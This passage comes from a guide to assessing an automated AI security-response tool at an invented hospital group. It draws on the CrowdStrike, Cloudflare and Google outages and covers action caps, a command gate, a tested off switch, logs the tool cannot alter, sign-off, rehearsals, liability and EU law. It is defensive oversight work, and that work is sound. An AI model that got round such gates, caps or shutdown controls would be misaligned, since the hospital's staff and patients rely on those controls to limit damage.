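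By early August 2024, CrowdStrike had corrected the count, added the missing check and started sending the correction to older versions. It had also begun testing every new set of rules and releasing it in stages, with a wait before each wider release. Customers could now choose when and where the rules install, and two outside firms had started reviewing the code.

The invented group could use such a setting to send updates to 40 laptops first. If a fault affects a share *q* of laptops, the chance that it shows up among *m* randomly chosen ones is

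1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

A fault that affects one laptop in ten would appear in the group of 40 more than 98% of the time, but one that affects one in a hundred would appear only about a third of the time. The organisation should therefore choose the 40 to include every model of laptop and every important program. It also has to wait long enough for a fault to appear, and the other 3,960 laptops go without the new protection in the meantime.

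**Cloudflare, November 2025.** Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and website owners can block requests by score. The model depends on a file listing the traits it should consider, which Cloudflare regenerated every five minutes and sent to its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline for 18 November, in UTC:

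- 11:05: Staff changed the permissions in a database. The query that produced the file began to return duplicate entries, and the file grew from about 60 traits to more than 200.
- 11:28: The file reached the machines that handle customers' traffic. Their software allowed at most 200 traits and had no way to handle a longer list, so it crashed. Visitors saw error pages.
- 11:31: An automated test detected the problem. The team at first suspected an attack. Only part of the database had the change, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. By coincidence, the company's status page, which runs elsewhere, went down too.
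- 13:37: The team was confident that the file was the cause.
- 14:30: An earlier version of the file was in place, and most traffic flowed again.

Cloudflare took 3 minutes to notice the fault, about two hours to identify it and another 53 minutes to act. A faster way to restore the file would have saved less than a third of that time.

The software rejected the oversized file but had no fallback. If it had kept using the previous file, websites would have stayed up with slightly outdated bot detection. An older version of the software did not crash, but gave every request a score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots would have blocked many real visitors. This is the closest any of the three cases comes to a wrongful action, and the cause was a missing score rather than a wrong judgement.

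Cloudflare already released its software in stages, but it sent configuration files everywhere within seconds. Less than three weeks after the first outage, another instant configuration change disrupted 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. In May, Cloudflare (2026) reported that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. Most configuration changes now go out gradually, and a system monitors each step and automatically reverses the change if it causes problems. How well this works won't be clear until another faulty file is released. An assessor should ask any vendor how it releases rules, settings and new versions of its models, because it may release these less cautiously than its main software.

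Cloudflare also chose a safe state for each part of its system. The software first tries to "fail stale", keeping the last working configuration. If that isn't possible, it either fails open, letting traffic through with reduced protection, or fails closed, stopping the traffic.

The invented group has to choose what each part of its tool does when it fails. If the program on a laptop crashes, the laptop stays connected, because a nurse needs the laptop more than the hospital needs that one program. The firewall keeps its last set of rules. If the gate fails, it refuses every command from the tool, so the hospital loses automatic responses but keeps its computers. An attacker who can crash the program on a laptop gets an unprotected laptop, so the crash has to raise an alert.

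**Google's disk-erasing automation.** Google uses automation to retire servers, and the last step is to erase their disks. According to Google's *Emergency Response*, a chapter in the company's book on running reliable systems, a routine test submitted two requests in a row to retire the same small group of servers:

1. The first request failed, so the automation ran again.
2. This time, its request for the list of machines returned an empty result.
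3. The automation passed the empty result on as a filter, without checking it.
4. The machine database treated an empty filter as matching everything, and sent the machines in all such installations around the world for erasure.

Engineers switched off all of their team's automation and, within an hour, moved the traffic to larger installations that the fault had not affected. Rebuilding took much longer because the system for reinstalling machines could not handle thousands of them at once. Most of the capacity was back within three days, and the rest returned over the next month or two.

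Perot and Schulman describe what appears to be the same incident slightly differently. In their version, an engineer tried to manually send one rack of machines for erasure, and the clean-up took two days. In both versions, a faulty query turned a small request into a global one.

The automation needed a check for empty inputs, but even without that check, a cap on the rate of erasure would have limited the damage. At 1% of machines an hour, engineers would have had most of an hour to respond with 99% of the machines still intact. Since 2009, Google has run the safety service that Perot and Schulman describe. They credit it with preventing many outages, but neither account dates the erasure, so it is unclear whether it happened before or after the service began.

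The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often took an empty search result as a sign that there was no attack. Software should treat an empty result as unknown and refer it to a person. The invented group's gate blocks any command with a blank target, an unrecognised name or more than 20 machines. Without these checks, a playbook told to isolate every laptop on a ward could isolate all 4,000 laptops if the ward's name were missing.

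Google describes another failure in which a limit probably helped. An engineer released a configuration change to a system that protects Google's services from abuse, and services across the company began to crash repeatedly. The affected system limited how quickly it sent full updates, which may have prevented a complete outage. The engineer happened to see colleagues' complaints and reversed the change within five minutes. The change had gone through a less thorough staged test because it seemed low-risk. Google concluded that changes need thorough staged testing even if they seem low-risk.

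### Undoing actions automatically

When an error gets past these limits, staff have to reverse it. Automatic undo can make that faster. The software saves the current state before each action, takes the action, watches whether the service still works, and restores the saved state if it doesn't. The agencies recommend that developers build rollback into AI agents, but they give no figures on how often it succeeds. Cloudflare uses automatic rollback for software changes, which it releases in stages. Each team defines in advance which measurements mean a release has failed, and a failed step starts the reversal automatically.

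This is harder for response actions because even a correct isolation stops something from working. A nurse loses the use of her laptop whether or not it has malware on it. If the undo software checked only for lost service, it would reconnect infected laptops along with clean ones. To tell them apart, it would need to determine whether there was an attack, which the tool may already have got wrong.

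The group therefore limits automatic undo to cases where lost service is good evidence of a mistake, such as when laptops won't start after a security update. A person decides whether to release an isolated laptop. Releases also go through the gate, with their own cap, because an intruder would want to reverse the tool's correct actions.

An undo procedure may fail if nobody has tested it. In one exercise, Google's engineers blocked access to a single test database out of a hundred, and many services unexpectedly failed. They tried to reverse the change, but the untested procedure was faulty, so they restored access within an hour using a different method that they had tested. Google now requires thorough tests of the undo procedure before any exercise of that size.

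Undoing an error can also fail if the error has disabled something needed to fix it. During Cloudflare's outage, many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had stopped working. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services.

Restoring an old state can cause new damage. Suppose the tool wrongly changes a firewall rule at nine o'clock, and at ten an engineer adds a rule for a new scanner. If the undo software restores the whole set of rules from before nine, it removes the engineer's rule and disconnects the scanner. The undo software should reverse only the tool's change, and stop if someone has edited the same rule since.

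Some actions can't be undone. Restoring a backup doesn't recover anything written after it was made, and nobody can recall a confidential email once a stranger has read it. If staff give a patient the wrong dose because the drug charts are missing, restoring the charts doesn't remove the drug from the patient's body. Restarting a server wipes its memory, which may hold the only trace of how an intruder got in.

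The group can sometimes replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. The tool can quarantine a suspicious file instead of deleting it, or copy a server's memory before restarting it. Both take storage space, and the intruder may still be active while the memory is being copied. If there is no reversible version, the group removes the tool's permission to take the action or has a person approve it each time.

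## Signing the assessment off, rehearsing failure and keeping it current

The invented hospital group has now decided which actions its tool may take alone, how staff can stop it, and what limits the gate enforces. Before the tool gets any control, the group puts these decisions into one record, and someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk signs it.

### One page of the record

The record has a page for each kind of action. The page below covers isolating computers, and every name, date and figure on it is invented.

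| Target | Permission | Worst case if the safeguards work | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office or ward laptop | Tool acts alone, up to 20 an hour and two per ward, then a halt | Level 2: 20 laptops offline | Accepted: about 44 wrongful isolations in a bad month, costing £17,600 |
| Laptop in an operating theatre | Person approves | Level 4: an analyst approves a wrong proposal during an operation | Accepted, if theatre staff confirm by phone first |
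| Server that no clinical service uses | Person approves | Level 2: an office service stops | Accepted |
| Patient-records server | Person approves | Level 3: records down for 90 minutes | Accepted |
| Drug-chart server | Person approves | Level 4: charts down for 90 minutes, against a limit of one hour | Accepted until 12 April only, with a pharmacist as second approver |

| Other entries | |
|---|---|
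| Tool | Model version 4.2, the version in the trial |
| Evidence | 130 proposals to isolate laptops, 36 of them right; 8 to isolate servers, 1 right |
| Other safeguards | Protected list; isolation of a laptop ends after eight hours unless an analyst confirms the attack; warning call at five isolations in an hour |
| Worst case if the gate fails | Level 4: all 4,000 laptops offline, 50 hours to visit them |
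| Owner | Ruth Osei, director of hospital operations |
| Who may pause the tool | Any analyst on duty |
| Signed | 11 January 2027 |
| Next review | 12 April 2027, or sooner after a listed event |

The figure of 44 wrongful isolations comes from the trial. The tool wrongly proposed isolating 94 laptops that month, 70 of them on the evening of the software update. The halt would have stopped that evening's run at 20, which, with the 24 from the rest of the month, makes 44, at a cost of £400 each. In the same month, the tool was right about 36 laptops, which saved up to £6,000 each, or up to £216,000 in total. A signatory can question any of these numbers, but would have nothing specific to question if the page only said "low residual risk".

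The page also gives the worst case if the gate fails, because the gate is software and can have faults. The group accepts this risk because an intruder with enough control to take over the gate could probably stop the hospital without it. But staff cannot yet restore the drug-chart server within the clinicians' limit, so the acceptance for that entry has an end date, and an extra safeguard applies until they can.

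### Who should sign

Organisations often assume that somebody is accountable for an automated decision without naming that person, according to *Making Automated Security Decisions Defensible*, a July 2026 paper from ISC2, a membership body for security professionals. The paper is based on a workshop of ISC2 members. Almost all of them had seen bad results from a decision by their security AI, and almost none could claim that their processes were fully documented and defensible. ISC2's summary doesn't give the number of participants, and people who join such a workshop may have had more trouble than most, so the findings don't show how common these problems are across the industry.

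Another of its 2026 papers, *Artificial Intelligence and Real Consequence*, draws on only ten professionals. ISC2 says the paper deals with where responsibility ends and accountability begins, and with an "unaccountable machine". In the invented group, the analysts are responsible for running the tool properly, and Osei is accountable for what happens when it runs. If the tool shuts down something vital, she cannot excuse it to the board by saying the AI made the decision.

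Under the NCSC's short guidance, as reprinted by New Business, people stay accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access they gave it, the safeguards around it and the consequences. The guidance advises that, before connecting an agent to real systems, organisations name who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. The invented group gives the incident reviews to someone who did not approve the access, so that nobody investigates their own decision.

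Each person signs for the part they are able to check:

- The medical director and the chief nurse sign the limits in hours and the protected list.
- The head of IT signs the restore times.
- The head of security signs the trial results and the gate's settings.
- The head of personnel signs the procedure for staff whose accounts the tool disables.
- The chief executive accepts the remaining risk, line by line, on behalf of the board.

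The group needs both the security team and a ward manager to sign the assessment, because the security team gets the blame for an intruder it misses while the wards bear most of the cost of a wrongful action. Suppose the security team counted only its own share of the £150,000 that wrongly isolating the patient-records server costs, say £10,000 of analysts' time. The threshold rule would then require only 10,000 / (250,000 + 10,000), or about 4%, instead of 37.5%, and the tool's 13% in the trial would seem to pass easily. A ward manager could make the opposite mistake by counting the whole cost of a wrongful isolation and none of the loss from an attack.

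Executives have a bias too. ISC2's July paper describes leaders who value AI because it speeds up work and removes layers of approval, so fewer people know about an action before it happens. The chief executive therefore signs each line of the assessment instead of a cover sheet.

The head of personnel is on the list because some of the tool's mistakes harm a particular person. ISC2 gives the example of an AI tool that wrongly isolates a user's login and alerts the security team, and perhaps others, to suspicious activity under that name. Restoring the account takes 15 minutes but doesn't clear the clerk's name. Within one working day, the invented group writes to everyone who received the alert to say she did nothing wrong.

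### Rehearsing four failures

Most of the durations in the record are estimates until staff have achieved them. Before rehearsing four failures, the group sets the pass marks, using the clinicians' limits where they exist. The results below are invented.

| Rehearsal | Pass mark | First attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong isolation of a laptop | User working again 10 minutes after calling | 8 minutes: pass |
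| Wrong isolation of a copy of the drug-chart server | Nurses can open charts within 60 minutes | 90 minutes: fail |
| Mass wrongful action | Gate stops at 20 laptops and two per ward; all working again within an hour | Gate worked; 2.5 hours to restore: fail |
| Loss of the tool during an attack | Staff notice within 10 minutes and isolate the intruder's laptop by hand within 60 | 7 and 48 minutes: pass |
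| Off switch, with the hospital network down | Tool stopped within 23 minutes of the fault | 31 minutes: fail |

To rehearse a wrong isolation, an organiser picks an office worker who has agreed to have her laptop cut off from the network at some point that week but doesn't know when. The analysts aren't told about the exercise. It tests whether she knows whom to call, and whether the analyst investigates or trusts the tool's record that the laptop is infected.

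Nobody should experiment on the live drug charts, so that exercise uses a copy of the server. But a copy lacks some of the server's connections to other systems, and those connections may be what fails. Once the exercise succeeds on the copy, the clinicians can schedule one interruption of the live server at a quiet hour, with printed charts on every ward and a pharmacist present.

The mass rehearsal uses 60 laptops from the training rooms, which staff enter in the inventory as 15 pretend wards of four. A script then sends the gate requests to isolate them all. The ward limit alone would allow 30, so if the gate stops at 20, with no more than two on any ward, both limits work. Releasing the laptops took too long because the organisers also declared the console out of action, so technicians had to visit each laptop. Only two technicians work at night, and they need 2.5 hours for 20 visits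 of 15 minutes each. The group could bring in three more technicians or lower the night cap to eight laptops. It could also decide that 2.5 hours is tolerable when no ward has lost more than two laptops, but changing a pass mark after failing it requires the same signatures as the original.

The group cannot rehearse losing all 4,000 laptops, but it can time the technicians' visits. If they take 22 minutes on average instead of 15, then 20 technicians would need about 73 hours to visit every laptop, almost a day longer than the estimate in the record.

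In the third rehearsal, organisers hide the tool's proposals from the analysts and hold back its actions while a harmless imitation attack begins. The organisers still see the proposals, and they end the exercise if a real attack appears. The analysts have to notice that proposals have stopped appearing, work through the alerts in the agreed order and isolate the right laptop by hand. They also release one laptop that the tool isolated before the simulated failure, to check that a technician can do this at the keyboard.

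The off switch passes if staff can stop the tool from the emergency laptop within the time the group estimated earlier. The first attempt took eight minutes longer than that because the day manager had taken the cupboard key home. Once the tool is stopped, staff watch the network equipment for an hour to confirm that no more commands arrive, including at a laptop that was asleep and at one in a consultant's home. An organiser also phones the vendor without the agreed proof of identity and asks for a shutdown, which the vendor should refuse.

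Even if staff pass the same rehearsal four times in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 53%, by the exact form of the rule of three. Rehearsals are much better for finding faults, such as the missing key, than for showing that none remain. The group therefore changes the organiser, the shift and the time of day each time.

### What recovery depends on

Airlines hit by the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 recovered at very different speeds. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *One year after travel meltdown, Delta-CrowdStrike dispute far from over* (2025) reports an estimated 7,000 cancelled Delta flights over five days, compared with about 1,500 at United. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, and that Delta suffered most because it relied more on CrowdStrike and Microsoft than its competitors did. CrowdStrike disputes this, and both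 it and Microsoft claim that Delta turned down their offers of help, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. Delta's crew-tracking system was among the worst affected, and an airline can't fly its aircraft without knowing where its pilots are. Whoever is right, the same faulty file did far more damage at one airline than at another, so an assessor should study how the organisation would recover as closely as the tool itself.

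The invented hospital group wants four things in place before it relies on any restore time.

The group needs emergency accounts that the tool cannot disable. It already has one and adds a second, held at a different hospital, in case nobody can reach the first. At least one must work when the central login system is down. Intruders would also want an account that is exempt from the tool, so any login to either account triggers a call to the whole on-call team, and staff change the password after every use.

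Staff also need a way to talk that doesn't depend on the affected network. Desk phones that run over the hospital network will stop when it does, and an intruder may be reading the email. The group gives the on-call team and each ward manager a mobile phone that doesn't rely on the hospital's systems, with the numbers printed on paper. Twice a year, someone calls the numbers at night to find out how many people answer.

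Backups can be relied on only after someone has restored from them. The tool's account must have no access to them, and one copy stays disconnected from the network. In the group's test, technicians restore the drug charts to a spare server, and a pharmacist compares 20 patients' charts with printed copies from the time of the backup. They record how long this takes and how much recent data is missing. If the group makes a backup every four hours, it can lose up to four hours of prescriptions. The group also backs up the protected list and the gate's settings, because a tool restored without them would run with none of its limits.

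Finally, the group needs logs that the tool cannot alter. The gate, the login system and the network equipment send copies of their logs to separate storage where entries can be added but not changed, and the people who run the tool cannot delete them. For each action, the log holds the evidence the tool received, the model version, the line of the permission table that applied, who approved the action, and what the network equipment recorded afterwards. An explanation written later by an AI agent cannot replace these entries. The group will need them to review an incident, and later perhaps to show a regulator, an insurer or a court.

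### Events that reopen the assessment

Many teams adjust a tool carefully at the start and then leave it alone. The workshop behind ISC2's July paper found that members commonly set an AI tool's parameters before and during deployment, but far less often kept revising them once it was running. The invented group lists the events that reopen its record:

| Event | What the group does again | In the meantime |
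|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | The trial without control | A person approves every action |
| The tool gains a permission | The list of actions and their severity scores | The gate blocks the new action |
| The group installs a critical system | The limit in hours, the protected list and a restore rehearsal | A person approves any action on that system |
| A near miss | The page for that action | A person approves that action |
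| A change of supplier | The whole assessment | The new tool only records what it would do |

Under the first row, a tool will never act alone if each trial takes a month and the vendor updates the model every month. The group therefore asks the vendor to keep the old version running, with its existing permissions, until the new one passes its trial. If the vendor can't offer this, the group needs at least the right to postpone updates.

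A near miss is an error that a safeguard or good luck stopped in time. Suppose an analyst is about to approve isolating the blood-fridge server when a building engineer, who happens to be in the room, tells her that the fridge alarms depend on it. The alarms stay on, but the request evidently didn't include what she needed to know. The group records the event as if the isolation had gone ahead, because the next analyst may have nobody there to warn them.

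A supplier can also change while the customer keeps the same product. CrowdStrike's report for the quarter to 30 April 2026 lists four companies it had bought since the previous September, one of which sells AI detection and response. A takeover may bring a different model, new data centres or different support staff. CMS warns against relying completely on a specialised vendor for support, since the vendor may raise its prices or withdraw the product. The group keeps its playbooks, protected list and trial results in a form that another supplier's tool could use.

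Some changes, such as analysts leaving one by one, are too gradual to count as an event, so the record also has a fixed review date. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which covers the UK government's voluntary code, ties the frequency of regular tasks to risk. They can be continuous, daily or weekly where the risk is high, and quarterly or annual where it is lower. The invented group checks the tool's precision weekly and reviews the whole record every quarter.

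### What a supplier will pay for

A customer may recover very little from the vendor of a tool that causes an outage. Ilia Kolochenko, a cyber security lawyer who also runs a security company, told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap such damages, which can leave the customer with a "nominal victory in court". Suppose the invented group's contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, £200,000. If the tool wrongly isolated all 4,000 laptops, the group would lose at least £1.6 million and recover at most an eighth of that.

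A warranty may not help either. CrowdStrike offers customers of its managed service, Falcon Complete, a limited warranty for certain costs of a security breach. A missed action might lead to such a breach, but a wrongful action isn't one, so an assessor should check whether the contract covers both kinds of error.

Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike may eventually show how far a customer can get past such limits in one American state. Delta, which puts its losses at more than $500 million, sued in Georgia in October 2024. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. CrowdStrike had argued that its subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems. ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*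 reports that the court still let the claim of unauthorised access continue, partly because Delta alleges that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates.

The judge decided only that Delta's allegations, if true, would be enough for a case. In its April 2026 report, CrowdStrike said that the two sides were still gathering evidence and that it could not estimate any loss. Nearly two years after the outage, no court had decided whether CrowdStrike owed Delta anything, so a customer should not count on a quick payment to fund its recovery.

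CrowdStrike's own expenses related to the outage add up to about $196 million after insurance, based on its April report and the annual figures in its *Commitments and Contingencies*. The company describes its settlement offers to certain customers as immaterial and says its insurers will cover them.

People affected less directly have had less success in court. A federal judge dismissed a suit by airline passengers because a US law on airline deregulation overrode their claims. In September 2026, a passenger asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*). That law covers airlines, so a hospital can learn little from these rulings about what its patients could claim.

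Insurance coverage can be uncertain too. *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* (Patti, 2026) reports that United's cyber insurer told a federal court it owed the airline nothing for the outage because third parties had already fully compensated United. The invented group should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers an outage caused by its own security tool when there is no attacker.

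The best time to improve these terms is before signing the contract. Besides a higher cap on liability, the group asks for notice of every model change, access to the tool's logs, a tested shutdown at the vendor's end and help moving to another supplier.

### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in certain critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the infrastructure covered as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Hospitals are not on this list. Even in the listed sectors, components intended solely for cyber security should not qualify as safety components, according to the European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, though a recital only explains how to read a law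 and is not itself a rule.

The word "solely" matters because a tool that also adjusts a hospital's ventilation has a second purpose. In 2026 the European Union changed the definition of a safety component to cover a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and also one whose failure endangers them. According to the EU's explanation of the change, the provider determines a system's intended purpose, so a buyer should get that purpose from the vendor in writing. A tool that can cut off the drug charts could seem to fit the second half of the definition, in which case the recital is the main argument against treating it as a safety component.

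Products covered by their own EU safety rules need a separate check. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document under which AI security components in internet-connected devices would count as high-risk. The document appears to predate the new definition, but a hospital that buys a connected medical device with built-in AI security should still ask the manufacturer how it classifies the device. For the infrastructure category, the EU has moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

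Two other EU laws matter more to most organisations that use such a tool. NIS2, a directive on cyber security, covers many larger organisations in essential sectors, including healthcare. It requires them to manage backups, disaster recovery and crises. Their management bodies must also approve and oversee the security measures, which is another reason for the board to sign. After learning of a significant incident, an organisation has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, then a month from that notification to send a final report. An incident doesn't have to involve an attacker, so a tool that wrongly isolates a hospital's laptops could trigger these deadlines. NIS2 takes effect through national laws, which differ in detail.

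DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, has applied directly to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. They must test their continuity plans at least once a year and be able to restore backups on systems separate from the originals. They must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it at the latest. A firm that buys its security tool from a supplier remains fully responsible for meeting these duties.

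NIS2 would apply to the invented group only for any hospitals it had in the EU, and DORA would not apply to it. If the group opened a hospital in Dublin, it would add drafting the 24-hour warning to the mass rehearsal. Someone would do this while the technicians release the laptops, using only the emergency laptop and the protected logs.
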